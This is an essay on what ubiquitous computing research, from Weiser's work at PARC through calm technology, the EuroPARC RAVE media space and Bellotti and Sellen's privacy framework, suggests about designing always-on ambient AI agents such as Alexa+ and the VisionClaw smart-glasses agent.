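# What ubiquitous computing research teaches about always-on AI agents

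## Ubiquitous computing and the new ambient agents

Ubiquitous computing spreads computing through rooms, objects and clothing instead of keeping it in a personal computer. The field, also called pervasive computing, began around 1988 at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. Its founders wanted computers to be so plentiful, and to fit so well into ordinary activity, that people would stop noticing them. For more than two decades, researchers built offices that tracked their staff and handheld guides that changed with a visitor's position in an exhibition. The PARC researchers worked among their own prototypes every day.

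Companies now sell products close to what these researchers described. The newest are moving towards ambient AI agents, which continuously sense their surroundings or a person's activity, store what they sense, and can act without a new command each time. Ubiquitous computing research is relevant to these agents because its researchers learned early, at small scale and with crude sensors, what it is like to live with machines that record the people around them.

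### What the PARC group proposed

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist who had just joined PARC, drew on two lines of work when he started the Ubiquitous Computing program there in early 1988. In late 1987, members of PARC's electronics laboratory had proposed wall-sized displays that people could use as easily as a whiteboard. Meanwhile, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and her colleagues were observing how office workers actually used technology, as opposed to how they claimed to use it. *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* (Weiser, Gold and Brown, 1999) describes the program as at first simply a response to the problems of the personal computer, which demanded too much attention and cut people off from one another.

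*The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) presented ubiquitous computing to the public in *Scientific American*, with writing as its model. Literate people absorb a street sign without deciding to read it, and print comes in every size from candy wrappers to billboards. By this analogy, a powerful laptop is like a single very important book. Weiser also used the electric motor as a precedent. Around 1900, a factory had one engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. By 1991, the shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors, which drivers didn't think about. He expected computers to become similarly numerous and unnoticed.

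The group settled on three sizes of device, each modelled on something that already carried information in an office.

| Device | Scale | Everyday counterpart | Number per person | PARC prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | inch | sticky note, label | hundreds | ParcTab |
| Pad | foot | sheet of scrap paper | tens | ParcPad |
| Board | yard | whiteboard, bulletin board | one or two | LiveBoard |

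Weiser adopted the numbers as a slogan in a 1993 article for computer scientists, and PARC never came close to them. By the end of 1992 the lab had built 22 pads over three generations. Pads were also a stranger idea than the tablets that later resembled them, because they had no owner or identity. People would grab whichever one was nearest, and Weiser considered a pad a failure if they had to carry it from place to place.

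The tab became part of daily life more than the other devices did. *An Overview of the ParcTab Ubiquitous Computing Experiment* (Want, Schilit and colleagues, 1995) describes a 215-gram device with a 128-by-64-pixel monochrome screen. It exchanged infrared signals with a transceiver on the ceiling. Walls stop infrared light, so each room formed its own cell and the network could tell which room a tab was in. About 41 people took part as users and developers, and they wrote more than two dozen applications, including e-mail, shared drawing and remote control of office appliances. Whoever brewed a fresh pot of coffee pressed a button on a tab that sat on the coffee maker, a message appeared on everyone's screen, and people gathered in the hallway to talk. By 1994 the full system was in everyday use at PARC. Xerox also sold a few hundred LiveBoards through a subsidiary, which it closed in 1998.

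Very little of this depended on clever software. Weiser held that a computer that can merely detect which room it is in can adapt usefully without any artificial intelligence. His favourite example was an automatic appointment diary. Staff wore active badges, clip-on devices that identified themselves to receivers around the building. If several badges stayed in one room for a while, the system recorded a meeting and listed the files open on the room's display as its subject.

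### Context-aware computing and ambient intelligence

The diary is an early context-aware system, meaning that it changes what it does according to sensed facts such as place, time, identity or activity. For Want and colleagues, context included the name of the room, the people nearby, the state of printers and coffee machines, and physical measures such as temperature and light. They imagined an employee who is going to show his manager some figures and checks the tab to confirm that she is in and alone. When he asks for a printout, the system sends it to the closest printer.

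*Context-awareness in wearable and ubiquitous computing*, a 1997 paper from a Georgia Tech group, describes the general mechanism in four steps. The system collects information on the user's physical, informational or emotional state, analyses it alone or together with earlier information, performs some action, and then repeats the process with some adaptation based on previous rounds. Developers of AI agents use nearly the same loop today, with different vocabulary.

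*Charting Past, Present, and Future Research in Ubiquitous Computing* (Abowd and Mynatt, 2000) sorted the field's work into three themes. Natural interfaces took speech, handwriting and gesture as input. Context-aware applications included telephone systems that forwarded a call to wherever its recipient was. Automated capture and access meant recording live events so that people could return to them later. Ambient displays, which put information at the edge of people's attention, belong with these themes too. The best known is the Dangling String, which the artist Natalie Jeremijenko made at PARC. A motor spun a length of string faster as network traffic rose, so that people nearby could see when the network was busy and, at its busiest, faintly hear it.

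In Europe, the same ambitions were called ambient intelligence, a term that consultants for the electronics company Philips coined in 1998. People's surroundings were meant to recognise them, adapt to them and anticipate their wishes. An advisory group to the European Commission published scenarios of what daily life might be like in 2010, and the Commission used the vision to launch a research programme worth 3.7 billion euros. Ambient intelligence promised much more than the self-writing diary had, because predicting what people would like is much harder than knowing which room they are in.

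The equipment of the time could not do this, as the researchers knew. In *The Human Experience*, Abowd, Mynatt and Rodden (2002) divided context into who, where, when, what and why. Existing systems were reasonably good at identifying who and where. Most ignored the passage of time, and they either assumed what the user was doing or left the question open. Working out why was harder still, and the three could suggest only that heart rate, body temperature and the skin's electrical response might be a useful place to start. Even location tracking was patchy, because satellite positioning failed indoors and no indoor system suited every building.

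### The loop of an ambient AI agent

An ambient AI agent repeats four steps: sensing, inferring, remembering and acting. It takes in sound, images, body signals or a record of someone's work on a computer. A model turns those signals into a description of the situation, such as "someone is holding up a box of cereal". The agent stores part of that description to retrieve later. It then acts by speaking, changing a setting or using other software, and senses the result. Memory also influences the other steps, so what the agent stored last month affects how it interprets the scene today.

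Lee's survey *Proactive Computing* (2026) distinguishes systems that respond to requests, systems that adapt to the present situation, systems that predict, and proactive systems, which act before the user asks. In Lee's account, a system that predicts well is not proactive unless it also decides whether, when and how to act. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as always on if information it kept from earlier sessions can shape or authorise what it does next, whether or not it runs continuously. An ambient agent must be proactive and always on in these senses, and must also sense continuously. Weiser distinguished ubiquitous computing from autonomous agents.

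No product of late 2026 fits the definition perfectly, but several come close.

**At home.** On 28 October 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a built-in camera. The owner can hold up a board game and have Alexa, the company's voice assistant, explain the rules, or show it a cereal box to reorder the cereal. A model recognises what the camera and microphones pick up. Alexa+, the version built on generative AI, stores users' preferences, the Japanese site Tanoshii News (2026) reports in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*. At the Tokyo launch a presenter asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant without naming it, and the assistant went to check for a free table. Wilmot (2026) reports in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Alexa+ can also book a holiday.

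All of those examples begin with a request. The Echo Time alarm clock, a cheaper device from the same launch, can act without one. *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see* (Popa, 2026) reports that the clock uses ultrasound to sense its owner's breathing and can choose when to wake them, within 10 to 60 minutes of the set alarm. Sleep sensing is off unless the owner opts in. Weiser's 1991 article describes a very similar clock, which detects a woman named Sal rolling about before she wakes and offers her coffee, though it recognises only the words "yes" and "no".

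Progress in Google's rival products is still uneven. In July, Horne (2026) reported in *Google Home's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* that Google's home assistant, Gemini for Home, now keeps the context of a conversation for 15 minutes, so users can ask a follow-up question without repeating themselves. Google's home cameras gained a "Pet Memory" feature in June (Diaz, 2026, *Pets are family, too*). Yet in November, Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*, still described timers and bedroom lights as recurring problems for users.

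**On the body.** Smart glasses such as the Ray-Ban Meta put sensors at eye level. Depending on the model, they may carry cameras, microphones, motion sensors and eye trackers, and AI models can then interpret the scene from the wearer's point of view. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, a November survey by Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), cites industry figures showing that shipments of glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. The later steps of the loop are less mature, and the survey lists understanding users over time and proactive assistance under human control among the directions for future research. Weiser anticipated this use too. He imagined asking for the designer of "that suit I liked last week", which the system could answer because it knew where both the person and the suit had been.

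Ding and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that remembers a software project's conventions across weeks. Its surroundings are digital, so it needs no microphone. It reads the code and the output of the tools it runs, infers what to do next, stores what it learned about the project, and changes the code. They also describe a customer-support agent that carries one case across many sessions and several human operators. Such agents often wait for an assignment, but some also store triggers, which are conditions under which they start work by themselves. The PARC diary could log that a meeting had taken place, while a present-day agent can also do the work the meeting was about.

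### What has changed since 2005

The largest change is in inference. A context-aware system of 2005 could recognise only situations its builders had prepared it for, whereas general language and vision models can handle things nobody listed in advance. Lee cites CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which could classify pictures in more than 30 collections without special training for each. The gain is uneven, though. Models that recognise activities from a watch's motion sensors still transfer poorly between users and devices, and multimodal models sometimes hallucinate (describe things that are not in the input). Telling whether someone is stressed is much harder than recognising a cereal box in front of a camera, and is closer to the "why" that the systems of 2002 could not infer.

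The range of actions an assistant can take has also become open-ended. Each ParcTab application did what its programmer had written. In July 2026 Amazon gave Alexa+ a wallet for purchases by voice and support for the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which AI models call outside software, according to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026). Every new integration adds to what the assistant can do, so a user can no longer learn the full list of actions, and some of them spend money.

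The first tabs had only 8 kilobytes of permanent storage, but Weiser foresaw that storage would become so abundant that people would almost never need to delete old files. Keeping those files has consequences when they can affect what a machine does. Ding and colleagues point out that a saved preference can silently fill in the details of a later action, and that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence. They classified 435 works on always-on agents and found that researchers concentrate on accumulating and retrieving information, and do much less work on correcting it, withdrawing it or undoing its effects.

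The systems also differ in who runs them. PARC's network belonged to the laboratory, and its own staff maintained it. An Echo is in someone's kitchen, but parts of it run on computers owned by Amazon, which also sells the cereal. An indicator shows when the camera is streaming to those computers, and a button turns off the microphones and camera. Lee describes a hierarchy of places where the computing can happen, from the device itself through a phone or a local server to the cloud. Computing farther from the device has more capacity but less privacy and less predictable speed, and the largest models run in the cloud. The operator can also change a product after selling it, as Google did when it replaced the older Assistant with Gemini on speakers that people already owned.

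### Three questions for an old lesson

A finding from 1993 or 2005 may still hold for an ambient agent, but it may be out of date if it depended on the equipment of the time.

Ubiquitous computing findings that rest on human attention, memory and manners ought to carry over to ambient agents almost intact, because these change slowly. Abowd and colleagues, for example, worried in 2002 that displays all around a room would overwhelm people's attention, which is just as limited now. Findings about manners need some allowance, since manners can shift within a generation.

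A lesson from ubiquitous computing may apply less today if it rests on the weak sensors and inference of its time. For example, if researchers advised designers to leave a decision to people because the system kept guessing wrong, better guesses weaken that advice. Better sensing can also strengthen a lesson, such as one about privacy, because a camera connected to a vision model can reveal far more about a person than a badge that reported a room number.

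Advice from ubiquitous computing research may depend on who owned and ran the system. The people whom the ParcTab tracked were largely the people who had built it, and Weiser described his colleagues as guinea pigs. Even so, Weiser and colleagues recalled newspaper headlines along the lines of "Big Brother Comes to the Office". A PARC researcher who disliked what the network recorded could at least find its programmers down the corridor. Amazon says its new Alexa has hundreds of millions of users, so any advice that assumed users were this close to the people running the system needs checking before it is applied to a company of that size.

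## Invisibility: what it means for a computer to disappear

Weiser and his colleagues at PARC wanted computers to be invisible, which can mean three things. A tool is invisible when a practised user stops noticing it. A device is invisible when the people it senses cannot see it. A process is invisible when nobody can inspect it, even someone who knows it is running. The PARC group wanted tools that people stop noticing, but these tend to come with hidden devices and opaque processes.

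Weiser (1993), in *The World is Not a Desktop*, used eyeglasses as an example of a tool that goes unnoticed. The wearer looks at the world, not at the lenses, just as a blind man tapping a cane feels the street. Neither the glasses nor the cane is hidden. Much of this comes from practice. Weiser could still type commands for the text editor vi long after he had consciously forgotten them. A tool can also become noticeable again. In a conference talk, *Building Invisible Interfaces*, Weiser (1994) pointed out that a dull or skipping pencil draws attention away from the writing and to itself.

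Of the different ways to stop a computer demanding attention, the easiest is to make it small and put it inside something else. *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (Weiser, 1992) gives this as its method, describing invisible computing as tiny, embedded and attachable. In 1991 Weiser had already predicted that most of these computers would be "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor", like the ones in thermostats and ovens. But a computer inside a wall is hidden from everyone in the room, including visitors who never learned to use it or got used to it. Weiser warned that a single rogue tab could record everything that happened in a room, and that hundreds of networked sensing computers could make earlier totalitarianism look like anarchy.

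Processes become opaque in a similar way. When a computer handles the details itself, it stops bothering people, but they no longer see those details. Weiser treated this as an open design problem. He asked how much of a wireless network's changing speed a program should hide from its user, and how a device could keep people aware of the power it was using. For the second problem, he suggested a fuel-economy meter or the equivalent of black exhaust smoke. He thought "seamless" was a misleading goal and asked instead for "seamful systems, with beautiful seams", in which different parts stay recognisably different. He wanted computers that people could both ignore and look into, which is harder than putting them out of sight. In *Ubiquitous Computing*, Weiser (1996) admitted that PARC's prototypes had sometimes been invisible but had more often failed to be.

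### The butler and the better airplane

Weiser gave his 1992 talk at a symposium on interface agents, programs that act as personal assistants between people and their computers. The MIT Media Lab hosted the symposium, and its head, Nicholas Negroponte, was the best-known advocate of such agents. In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) recalled arguing with Negroponte on a Media Lab stage in front of 700 people, while an actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers and made snide remarks. Weiser found the butler fun up to a point, but distracting and intrusive.

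The butler was the picture he attacked in the talk. Weiser quoted a description of the ideal computer as a "well-trained, long-standing English butler" who knows its owner's habits, friends and goals. He took this to mean that the owner talks to the agent, that it watches and learns what the owner needs, that it has knowledge or even a personality, and that it is an assistant. He then listed four myths behind the picture. One was about voice recognition, which he thought would matter little. The others were about people:

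- Agent designers assume that people know what they want and that a smart assistant could help them get it. Weiser thought that people muddle through, take opportunities as they come and never do exactly the same thing twice. An assistant that watches them therefore has no fixed list of needs to learn.
- The term "user interface" implies a boundary between people and the world. Weiser replied that people dwell in the world and form a working whole with it. He asked whether marriage was a "spousal interface problem" that better graphics would improve.
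- The butler picture assumes that hierarchy helps, with one party commanding and the other obeying. Weiser thought that good leaders succeed by understanding and coaching, and he noted that presidents have little control over their own bureaucracies.

Weiser's main example was a pilot who needs help flying. An agent designer would build something like a co-pilot, which watches the aircraft's systems, offers advice, answers questions, and calls out "collision, collision, go right and down" when another plane comes too close. A ubiquitous computing designer would build a simpler, better airplane, without concentrating the expertise in one place. The arrangement of controls, windows and displays would give the pilot a continuous background sense of the surrounding airspace. Weiser said this pilot would no more fly into another plane than try to walk through a wall.

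Both designs could use the same sensors, but the co-pilot tracks the other plane itself and gives the pilot an order at the last moment, whereas the display lets the pilot know about the plane all along. Weiser (1993), in *Some Computer Science Issues in Ubiquitous Computing*, made a similar comparison with lifting a heavy object. A person can call in a strong assistant or become stronger, and he allowed that there are times when both are good. This applies to flying too, because a background display helps only a pilot who is taking it in, and a shouted warning is meant for one who isn't.

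Weiser's main objection to agents was that they keep the computer in the foreground, because the owner has to talk to the agent, give it orders and maintain some kind of relationship with it. He added a year later that even two people need a lot of time and attention to work together smoothly. He also distrusted the appeal of "the perfect, all-powerful slave". But he complained as well that the agent idea did not go far enough, and that an "anticipatory computer, that needs no commands" would be much better. That is hard to reconcile with another slide from the same talk, which gives the motto for ubiquitous computing as "when I want your help I'll ask for it". A designer of ambient agents could therefore quote Weiser in support of either a computer that needs no commands or one that waits for a request.

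Near the end of the talk Weiser listed problems with his own position. "A good butler is also invisible", he wrote, and people want a personal butler, "not just a better life". He added that ubiquitous computing was harder to build, because it required completely new systems, and that it gave doctoral students and product makers less clear goals. He thought an intelligent agent was the better model for some jobs, such as filtering information and controlling who can reach a person.

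The remark about the good butler is the most damaging objection, because the charge that agents stay in the foreground doesn't apply to a discreet butler. Weiser's last slide partly answers this objection by separating two disagreements. One is about the end, which may be invisibility or explicit interaction. The other is about the means, which may be abilities spread through the surroundings or expertise concentrated in one place. A discreet butler, like an ambient agent that works in the background, achieves Weiser's end of invisibility through his opponents' means of concentrated expertise.

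### Calm technology and Sal's morning

*The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996) explains how something can leave the foreground and still be useful. It uses "periphery" for whatever people are attuned to without attending to it. For example, a driver attends to the road or a passenger and not to the engine, but notices an odd engine noise at once. Weiser and Brown define calm technology as technology that moves easily from the periphery to the centre of attention and back.

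Weiser and Brown gave two reasons why moving things between the periphery and centre of attention calms people. The periphery has room for far more than the centre, so people can keep in touch with many things without strain. People can also take control of something by bringing it to the centre, where they can act on it. An office with a window onto the hallway works this way. Its occupant can tell from people's movements that it is time for lunch, or see the same colleague peeking in for the third time. An open-plan office pushes too much to the centre, because workers feel obliged to respond politely to anyone who hangs around nearby. Weiser and Brown concluded that the individual, not the environment, must decide what moves to the centre.

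The Dangling String, the length of plastic that twitched with PARC's network traffic, was calm in the same way. Weiser and Brown called it a window onto the network. It carried no particular message, but it helped people make sense of an odd pause or a slow download. Once the novelty wore off, people used it without noticing it, but it still hung in plain sight and made an opaque process perceptible. Calm therefore requires more than staying out of the way, because people can bring something back to the centre of attention only if it has left some trace at the edge.

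In 1991 Weiser had tried to picture a whole morning of this kind. Sal's clock offers her coffee. Some of her windows show electronic trails of her neighbours' comings and goings, and others show that her children got up 15 and 20 minutes ago. The children notice that she is up and start making more noise. When she circles a quotation in her paper newspaper, the pen sends it to her office. The lost manual for her garage door opener beeps from behind some boxes. On the drive to work, a "foreview mirror" shows a traffic jam ahead and a new food shop on a side street, so she takes the next exit and gets a coffee.

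At work Sal shares a virtual office with Joe, a designer elsewhere in the company. Miniature copies of his screens sit in a corner of her desk, too small to read, but she feels in touch with his work when they change. Joe mentions a woman called Mary, and Sal can't remember who she is. Sal searches for recent meetings with more than six people who were new to her, and finds Mary's name.

Sal makes most of the decisions herself, with machines that inform her as the pilot's display informs the pilot. The mirror shows her the jam and she picks the exit. She also works out how to search for Mary. When the machines do act ahead of her, they stop short of finishing. Her office computers prepare to log her in as she enters the building but wait until she reaches her room. Her neighbours, though, were recorded so that Sal could "feel cozy in her street", and the story never takes their point of view.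 Weiser wrote that Sal sees trails and not video because of privacy conventions and practical data rates. Home networks now carry video easily, so only the first reason still applies.

### Rogers: engaged people instead of calm ones

Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction then at Indiana University, criticized Weiser's account of Sal's morning in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006). She described Sal as gliding through a life in which everything is done or laid out for her, and compared this with the landed aristocracy of Victorian England, whose servants were supposed to be invisible to them. Weiser had accused the agent designers of wanting a perfect slave, but by her comparison his own scenario contained a household staff, distributed through the clocks, windows and mirrors. The comparison also fits hidden devices well, since servants could still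 watch a family that ignored them.

Yvonne Rogers argued against Weiser's vision of calm computing partly because systems that guessed what people wanted had achieved little. She also had concerns that would apply even if such systems worked perfectly. She asked whether people would become worse at learning, remembering and thinking for themselves if they left these things to their surroundings, and how designers should decide which activities to take over. She wanted "proactive people" instead of proactive computers, and proposed that designers build tools for particular activities and places that make people think harder about what they are doing.

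In Ambient Wood, one of Rogers's examples, children explored a woodland with devices that played sounds of biological processes and showed images of organisms. The children set off some of these by moving around and collected others themselves. In another example, small groups of teenage girls used a phone application linked to a pedometer to compare how far each had walked. Rogers contrasted such projects with a care home where researchers had put load sensors in residents' beds to track their weight. The sensors could also show how well someone slept, or that a second person had got into the bed. The pedometers and bed sensors both monitored people's bodies, but the girls held their own data and argued about it among themselves, while other people interpreted the residents' data.

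Rogers had less evidence for engagement than for the failures of its rival. The pedometer study was preliminary. Evaluations of the children's projects were positive, but many of the projects needed a lot of equipment and many researchers, and Rogers herself raised the possibility that a cardboard box might stimulate children's imagination just as well. Engagement also has a limit that calm technology was meant to address. *The Broken Dream of Pervasive Sentient Ambient Calm Invisible Ubiquitous Computing* (Aylett and Quigley, 2015) defended Weiser by arguing that nobody can engage with twenty devices at once. It also argued that Rogers had applied the label "calm" to the wrong systems. Sal's clock asks whether she wants coffee before any is made, and Weiser and Brown wanted people to stay "serene and in control". A machine that inferred a need for coffee and made it without asking would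 belong to ambient intelligence.

Aylett and Quigley are right about calm technology as Weiser and Brown defined it. Rogers has a better case against Weiser's wish for a computer that needs no commands. Her worry about people's abilities also still applies even though the clock asks before making coffee, because the person still isn't doing the work.

### VisionClaw: an agent on smart glasses

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) discuss Weiser's debate with Negroponte in *VisionClaw* and built an agent on which to test it. The agent runs on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A phone app reduces the camera's video to about one image per second and streams it with the sound to Gemini Live, a Google model that holds spoken conversations. When the wearer asks for a task, the model passes it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, send e-mail, control household devices and search stored memories.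 The model then speaks the result. For example, a wearer can hold up a product and ask for it to be added to an Amazon cart without touching a screen. VisionClaw senses continuously while it is on and keeps a memory, but it acts only when the wearer speaks to it.

In the laboratory, 12 people each did four kinds of task with three systems. They wrote a note from a printed receipt, drafted an e-mail to the first author of a printed paper, looked up a book and put it in the cart if its rating was above 4.5, and controlled a smart light bulb. The first system was VisionClaw. The second was OpenClaw on a phone, which could act but had no visual input. The third was the glasses and Gemini Live without the agent, so participants could ask questions about what they saw but had to finish the task by hand.

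| Average result | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 86 seconds | 98 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Success rate | 85.4% | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Mental demand (0–20) | 2.83 | 4.50 | 4.83 |
| Frustration (0–20) | 2.58 | 2.83 | 5.17 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 5.08 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.00 | 5.50 | 4.92 |

VisionClaw was 13% faster than the phone agent and 37% faster than the glasses alone. With so few participants, though, its lead over the phone agent was not statistically significant on any task, and the phone agent was faster with the light bulb. VisionClaw succeeded on only 58% of the receipt tasks, against 100% for both other systems, mainly because it misread small print. People felt most in control with the phone agent, which had a screen and no camera, but the difference was significant only in comparison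 with the glasses alone. The study therefore gives weak support at best to the idea that a screen makes people feel more in control of an agent.

Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their daily lives in February and March 2026. They logged 555 spoken requests over 25.8 hours. This averages about ten requests and 28 minutes a day over their combined 55 days of use, so the trial provides little evidence about wearing such an agent all day. All four also knew how the system worked, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this affected how they used it and how much failure they tolerated.

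The four sorted their e-mail while brushing their teeth and saved conference posters by glancing at them. One looked at a crowd near a pier in San Francisco and asked what the line was for. The median reply took 12.2 seconds, but waiting was less stressful than on a phone because they could do something else in the meantime. They also found spoken morning briefings in bed much calmer than typing. But the agent seemed less reliable to them without a screen. They did not trust it with purchases or e-mails to important contacts unless they could check them on a screen, and they often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed.

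Weiser and Brown's example of a driver helps explain why the agent felt both calmer and less reliable. A driver can leave the engine's hum at the edge of attention and still hear when it changes. VisionClaw took waiting out of the centre of the wearer's attention but put nothing at the edge, not even a sound that would let the wearer follow a running task. Wearers could ignore the agent, as they could a good tool, but only because its work had become hidden from them.

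The glasses also hid from other people that they were recording. One participant realised during a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and told the agent to save it. This worked because the microphone had been capturing all along, which meant the other speaker was being recorded before anyone asked for a recording.

### What Weiser wanted and what he warned of

Weiser's 1992 talk contrasted the two approaches point by point, and VisionClaw falls on both sides.

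| | Interface agent, 1992 | Ubiquitous computing, 1992 | VisionClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting help | The machine does what it thinks the person means | The person asks when they want help | The person asks, and a model works out what they mean |
| Information about the person | All in one place | Partial, and spread over places, times and situations | A single memory that grows with use |
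| What the person deals with | The agent | The world | The agent, while doing something else |

The agent's memory is the part furthest from what Weiser wanted. One of the four participants imported years of Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote records into it, and Liu and colleagues found that the agent became more useful as this data accumulated. Owners of such agents therefore have a reason to collect everything in one place.

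Liu and colleagues partly agree with Weiser about the foreground. Speech lets people compute while they do something else, but the wearer still has to start every exchange aloud, which is awkward around other people. They suggest that later agents should act unprompted, for example by bringing up a shopping list when the camera shows a grocery store. They would also add faint visual cues to the glasses, because a stream of spoken notifications would fill the foreground again.

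An agent that acts unprompted would no longer be conspicuous, but Weiser's pilot also had to know where the other planes were. If an agent silently reorders the groceries, its owner knows less about the kitchen than someone who opens the cupboard. The agent is like a co-pilot that quietly takes the controls, which makes it closer to what Weiser warned of than to what he wanted, even though it is less intrusive than the butler on the Media Lab stage.

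The shopping list does better. It appears when the shopper can use it and leaves the buying to them, much as the foreview mirror left the choice of exit to Sal. A cue that a task is still running would be something like the hum of the engine for the wearer. Weiser thought an agent was the better model for some jobs, including sorting an inbox, which the VisionClaw users did a lot. People don't want a continuous background sense of their junk mail, but they do need to be able to look through what the agent threw away.

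## Awareness: knowing what is being sensed

People can look into a machine's work only if they know that it is sensing them. In the early 1990s, researchers at EuroPARC, Rank Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England, put cameras and microphones in their own offices and found that even regular users of the system forgot who could see them.

### RAVE and its four kinds of connection

The system, called RAVE (Ravenscroft Audio-Video Environment), was a media space, meaning that standing audio and video connections linked the offices. Each office had a camera, monitor, microphone and speakers, and people set up connections from their workstations. As Dourish (1993) explains in *Culture and Control in a Media Space*, RAVE reached everyone in the laboratory, including administrative staff who had no part in building it. Nobody had to use it, and people often pointed their cameras out of the window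 when they wanted to talk privately.

The designers modelled each connection on something people already did in offices.

| Connection | What it carried | How long it lasted | Everyday counterpart | How people knew about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | One-way video | A few seconds | Looking through a colleague's door while walking past | A sound at the start and end, and sometimes the viewer's name |
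| V-phone | Two-way audio and video | One call | A telephone call | Ringing, and the caller's name on the screen |
| Office-share | Two-way audio and video | As long as both people agreed, in some cases over a year | Sharing an office | Each person saw the other |
| Background | One-way video from a public area | Indefinitely | The view from an office window | A monitor beside the camera, showing its picture |

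A program called Godard handled every request for a connection. It looked up the preferences of the person at the other end, then accepted the request, rejected it or asked them. If that person had set no preferences, Godard rejected the request. People could also choose the sounds that went with a glance, such as a door opening beforehand and closing afterwards. These sounds were more popular than messages on the screen, probably because people could hear them without looking up.

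Dourish reports that many more people made themselves accessible once Godard was in place. They knew what was going on, could undo a choice they regretted, and could allow a quick glance without agreeing to anything longer. This is a counterexample to the idea that privacy controls make a system less useful. But Dourish helped build Godard and gives no figures, and the people looking in were colleagues.

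### Why regular users lost track

Most of the trouble came from long-lasting connections. Bellotti and Sellen's *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (1993) reports that users tended to forget about v-phone calls and office-shares that were still open. An office-share was supposed to need no warning sound, because each person could see the other. But when one of them switched off their camera or moved out of its view, the other saw a blank screen or an empty chair and easily forgot that the colleague could still see them.

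They were relying on a rule that works in ordinary rooms, where if you can't see someone, they usually can't see you. Designers can build this rule back into a system. Cruiser, a media space at the American company Bellcore, allowed only two-way connections, so nobody could look without being seen. Dourish points out that this made each look more intrusive. Two-way connections also need a person at both ends, and someone in front of an ambient agent's microphone has nobody to look back at.

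Bellotti and Sellen traced these problems to two effects of the technology. The first, disembodiment, is the loss of cues, such as posture, gaze and tone of voice, that people use to show they are present and to notice who else is. On RAVE, a colleague might be only a face on a monitor, and someone watching through a background connection could not be perceived at all, so people could give out information without realising it.

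Dissociation occurs when people can see the result of an action but not the action itself, so they can't easily tell who did it. In ShrEdit, a shared text editor, words changed on everyone's screen without a pointer to show who was changing them. An ambient agent in a shared home could easily cause the same problem. If the heating goes down, the household may not know whether someone turned it down, someone told the agent to, or the agent decided to after overhearing a complaint.

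Bellotti and Sellen set aside spying because they thought that accidental intrusions were likely to be much more common and that careful design could also limit deliberate abuse. Their focus on accidents was reasonable inside one laboratory, but it covers less of the problem when a company runs the system and has its own reasons for collecting data.

### Bellotti and Sellen's framework

RAVE's designers had worked with two principles, feedback and control. Feedback meant telling people when the system captured information about them, what it captured and who received it. Control meant letting people decide what information they gave out and who could get it. Bellotti and Sellen applied both principles to four matters, which gives eight design questions. Each cell below describes the ideal.

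| Matter | What feedback should people get? | What control should they have? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | When information about them enters the system, and what information | When to give out which information, with preferences that the system follows |
| Construction | What happens to the information inside the system, such as storage, processing or combination with other data | What the system does with it, including default behaviour and permissions |
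| Accessibility | Which people and which software can reach the information, and what they see or use | Who and what can have access to which information |
| Purposes | What people want the information for, which others may have to infer from how they process and access it | No technical control, but people who get good feedback can put social pressure on those who misuse information |

The feedback questions build on each other. People need to know what a system captured to understand what it does with their information, and they need to know about capture, construction and access to judge its purpose. Bellotti and Sellen considered capture the most important question for anyone worried about privacy. People who know what a system is picking up can adjust their behavior with the information's possible later uses in mind.

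They also listed eleven criteria for comparing possible designs. The first seven mainly protect privacy, and the last four apply to design in general.

- **Trustworthiness:** the system works reliably, people can understand it, and the consequences of an action stay within a situation they can grasp.
- **Appropriate timing:** feedback comes when people are most likely to need control and be able to use it.
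- **Perceptibility:** people notice the feedback.
- **Unobtrusiveness:** the feedback doesn't distract, annoy or overload them.
- **Minimal intrusiveness:** the feedback doesn't compromise anyone else's privacy.
- **Fail-safety:** if people do nothing to protect themselves, the system captures, processes and shares as little as possible.
- **Flexibility:** people can adjust the controls, because what counts as private varies with the situation and the relationship.
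- **Low effort:** the controls take few actions.
- **Meaningfulness:** people get information and controls that make sense to them, instead of raw data and unfamiliar commands.
- **Learnability:** people don't need a complicated model of the system, because the design draws on ways they already manage how they appear to others.
- **Low cost.**

Some of these conflict, most obviously perceptibility and unobtrusiveness. The Commons, a reading and meeting area at EuroPARC where many visitors spent time, had a camera whose video staff could watch from their offices. A monitor next to the camera showed people that they were in range and what they looked like, but it could be distracting. The researchers also tried a mannequin they called Toby, which drew attention because it looked like another person in the room.

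The researchers first put the camera inside Toby's head, which concealed it, and some visitors thought someone was hiding it on purpose. They then moved it to Toby's shoulder, where he appeared to be holding it. Toby was meant to reveal the camera, but the first position disguised it, even though the picture was much the same from both. Makers of smart glasses face a similar problem, because a camera in an ordinary-looking frame can seem concealed even if nobody meant to hide it.

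Neither the monitor nor Toby could show who was watching or when. Services could also take still images from the camera. One, a video diary called Vepys, photographed people at intervals through whichever camera was near them and stored the pictures as a record of their day. A visitor who noticed Toby knew about the camera but had no way to learn about the diary.

### Two unpleasant discoveries

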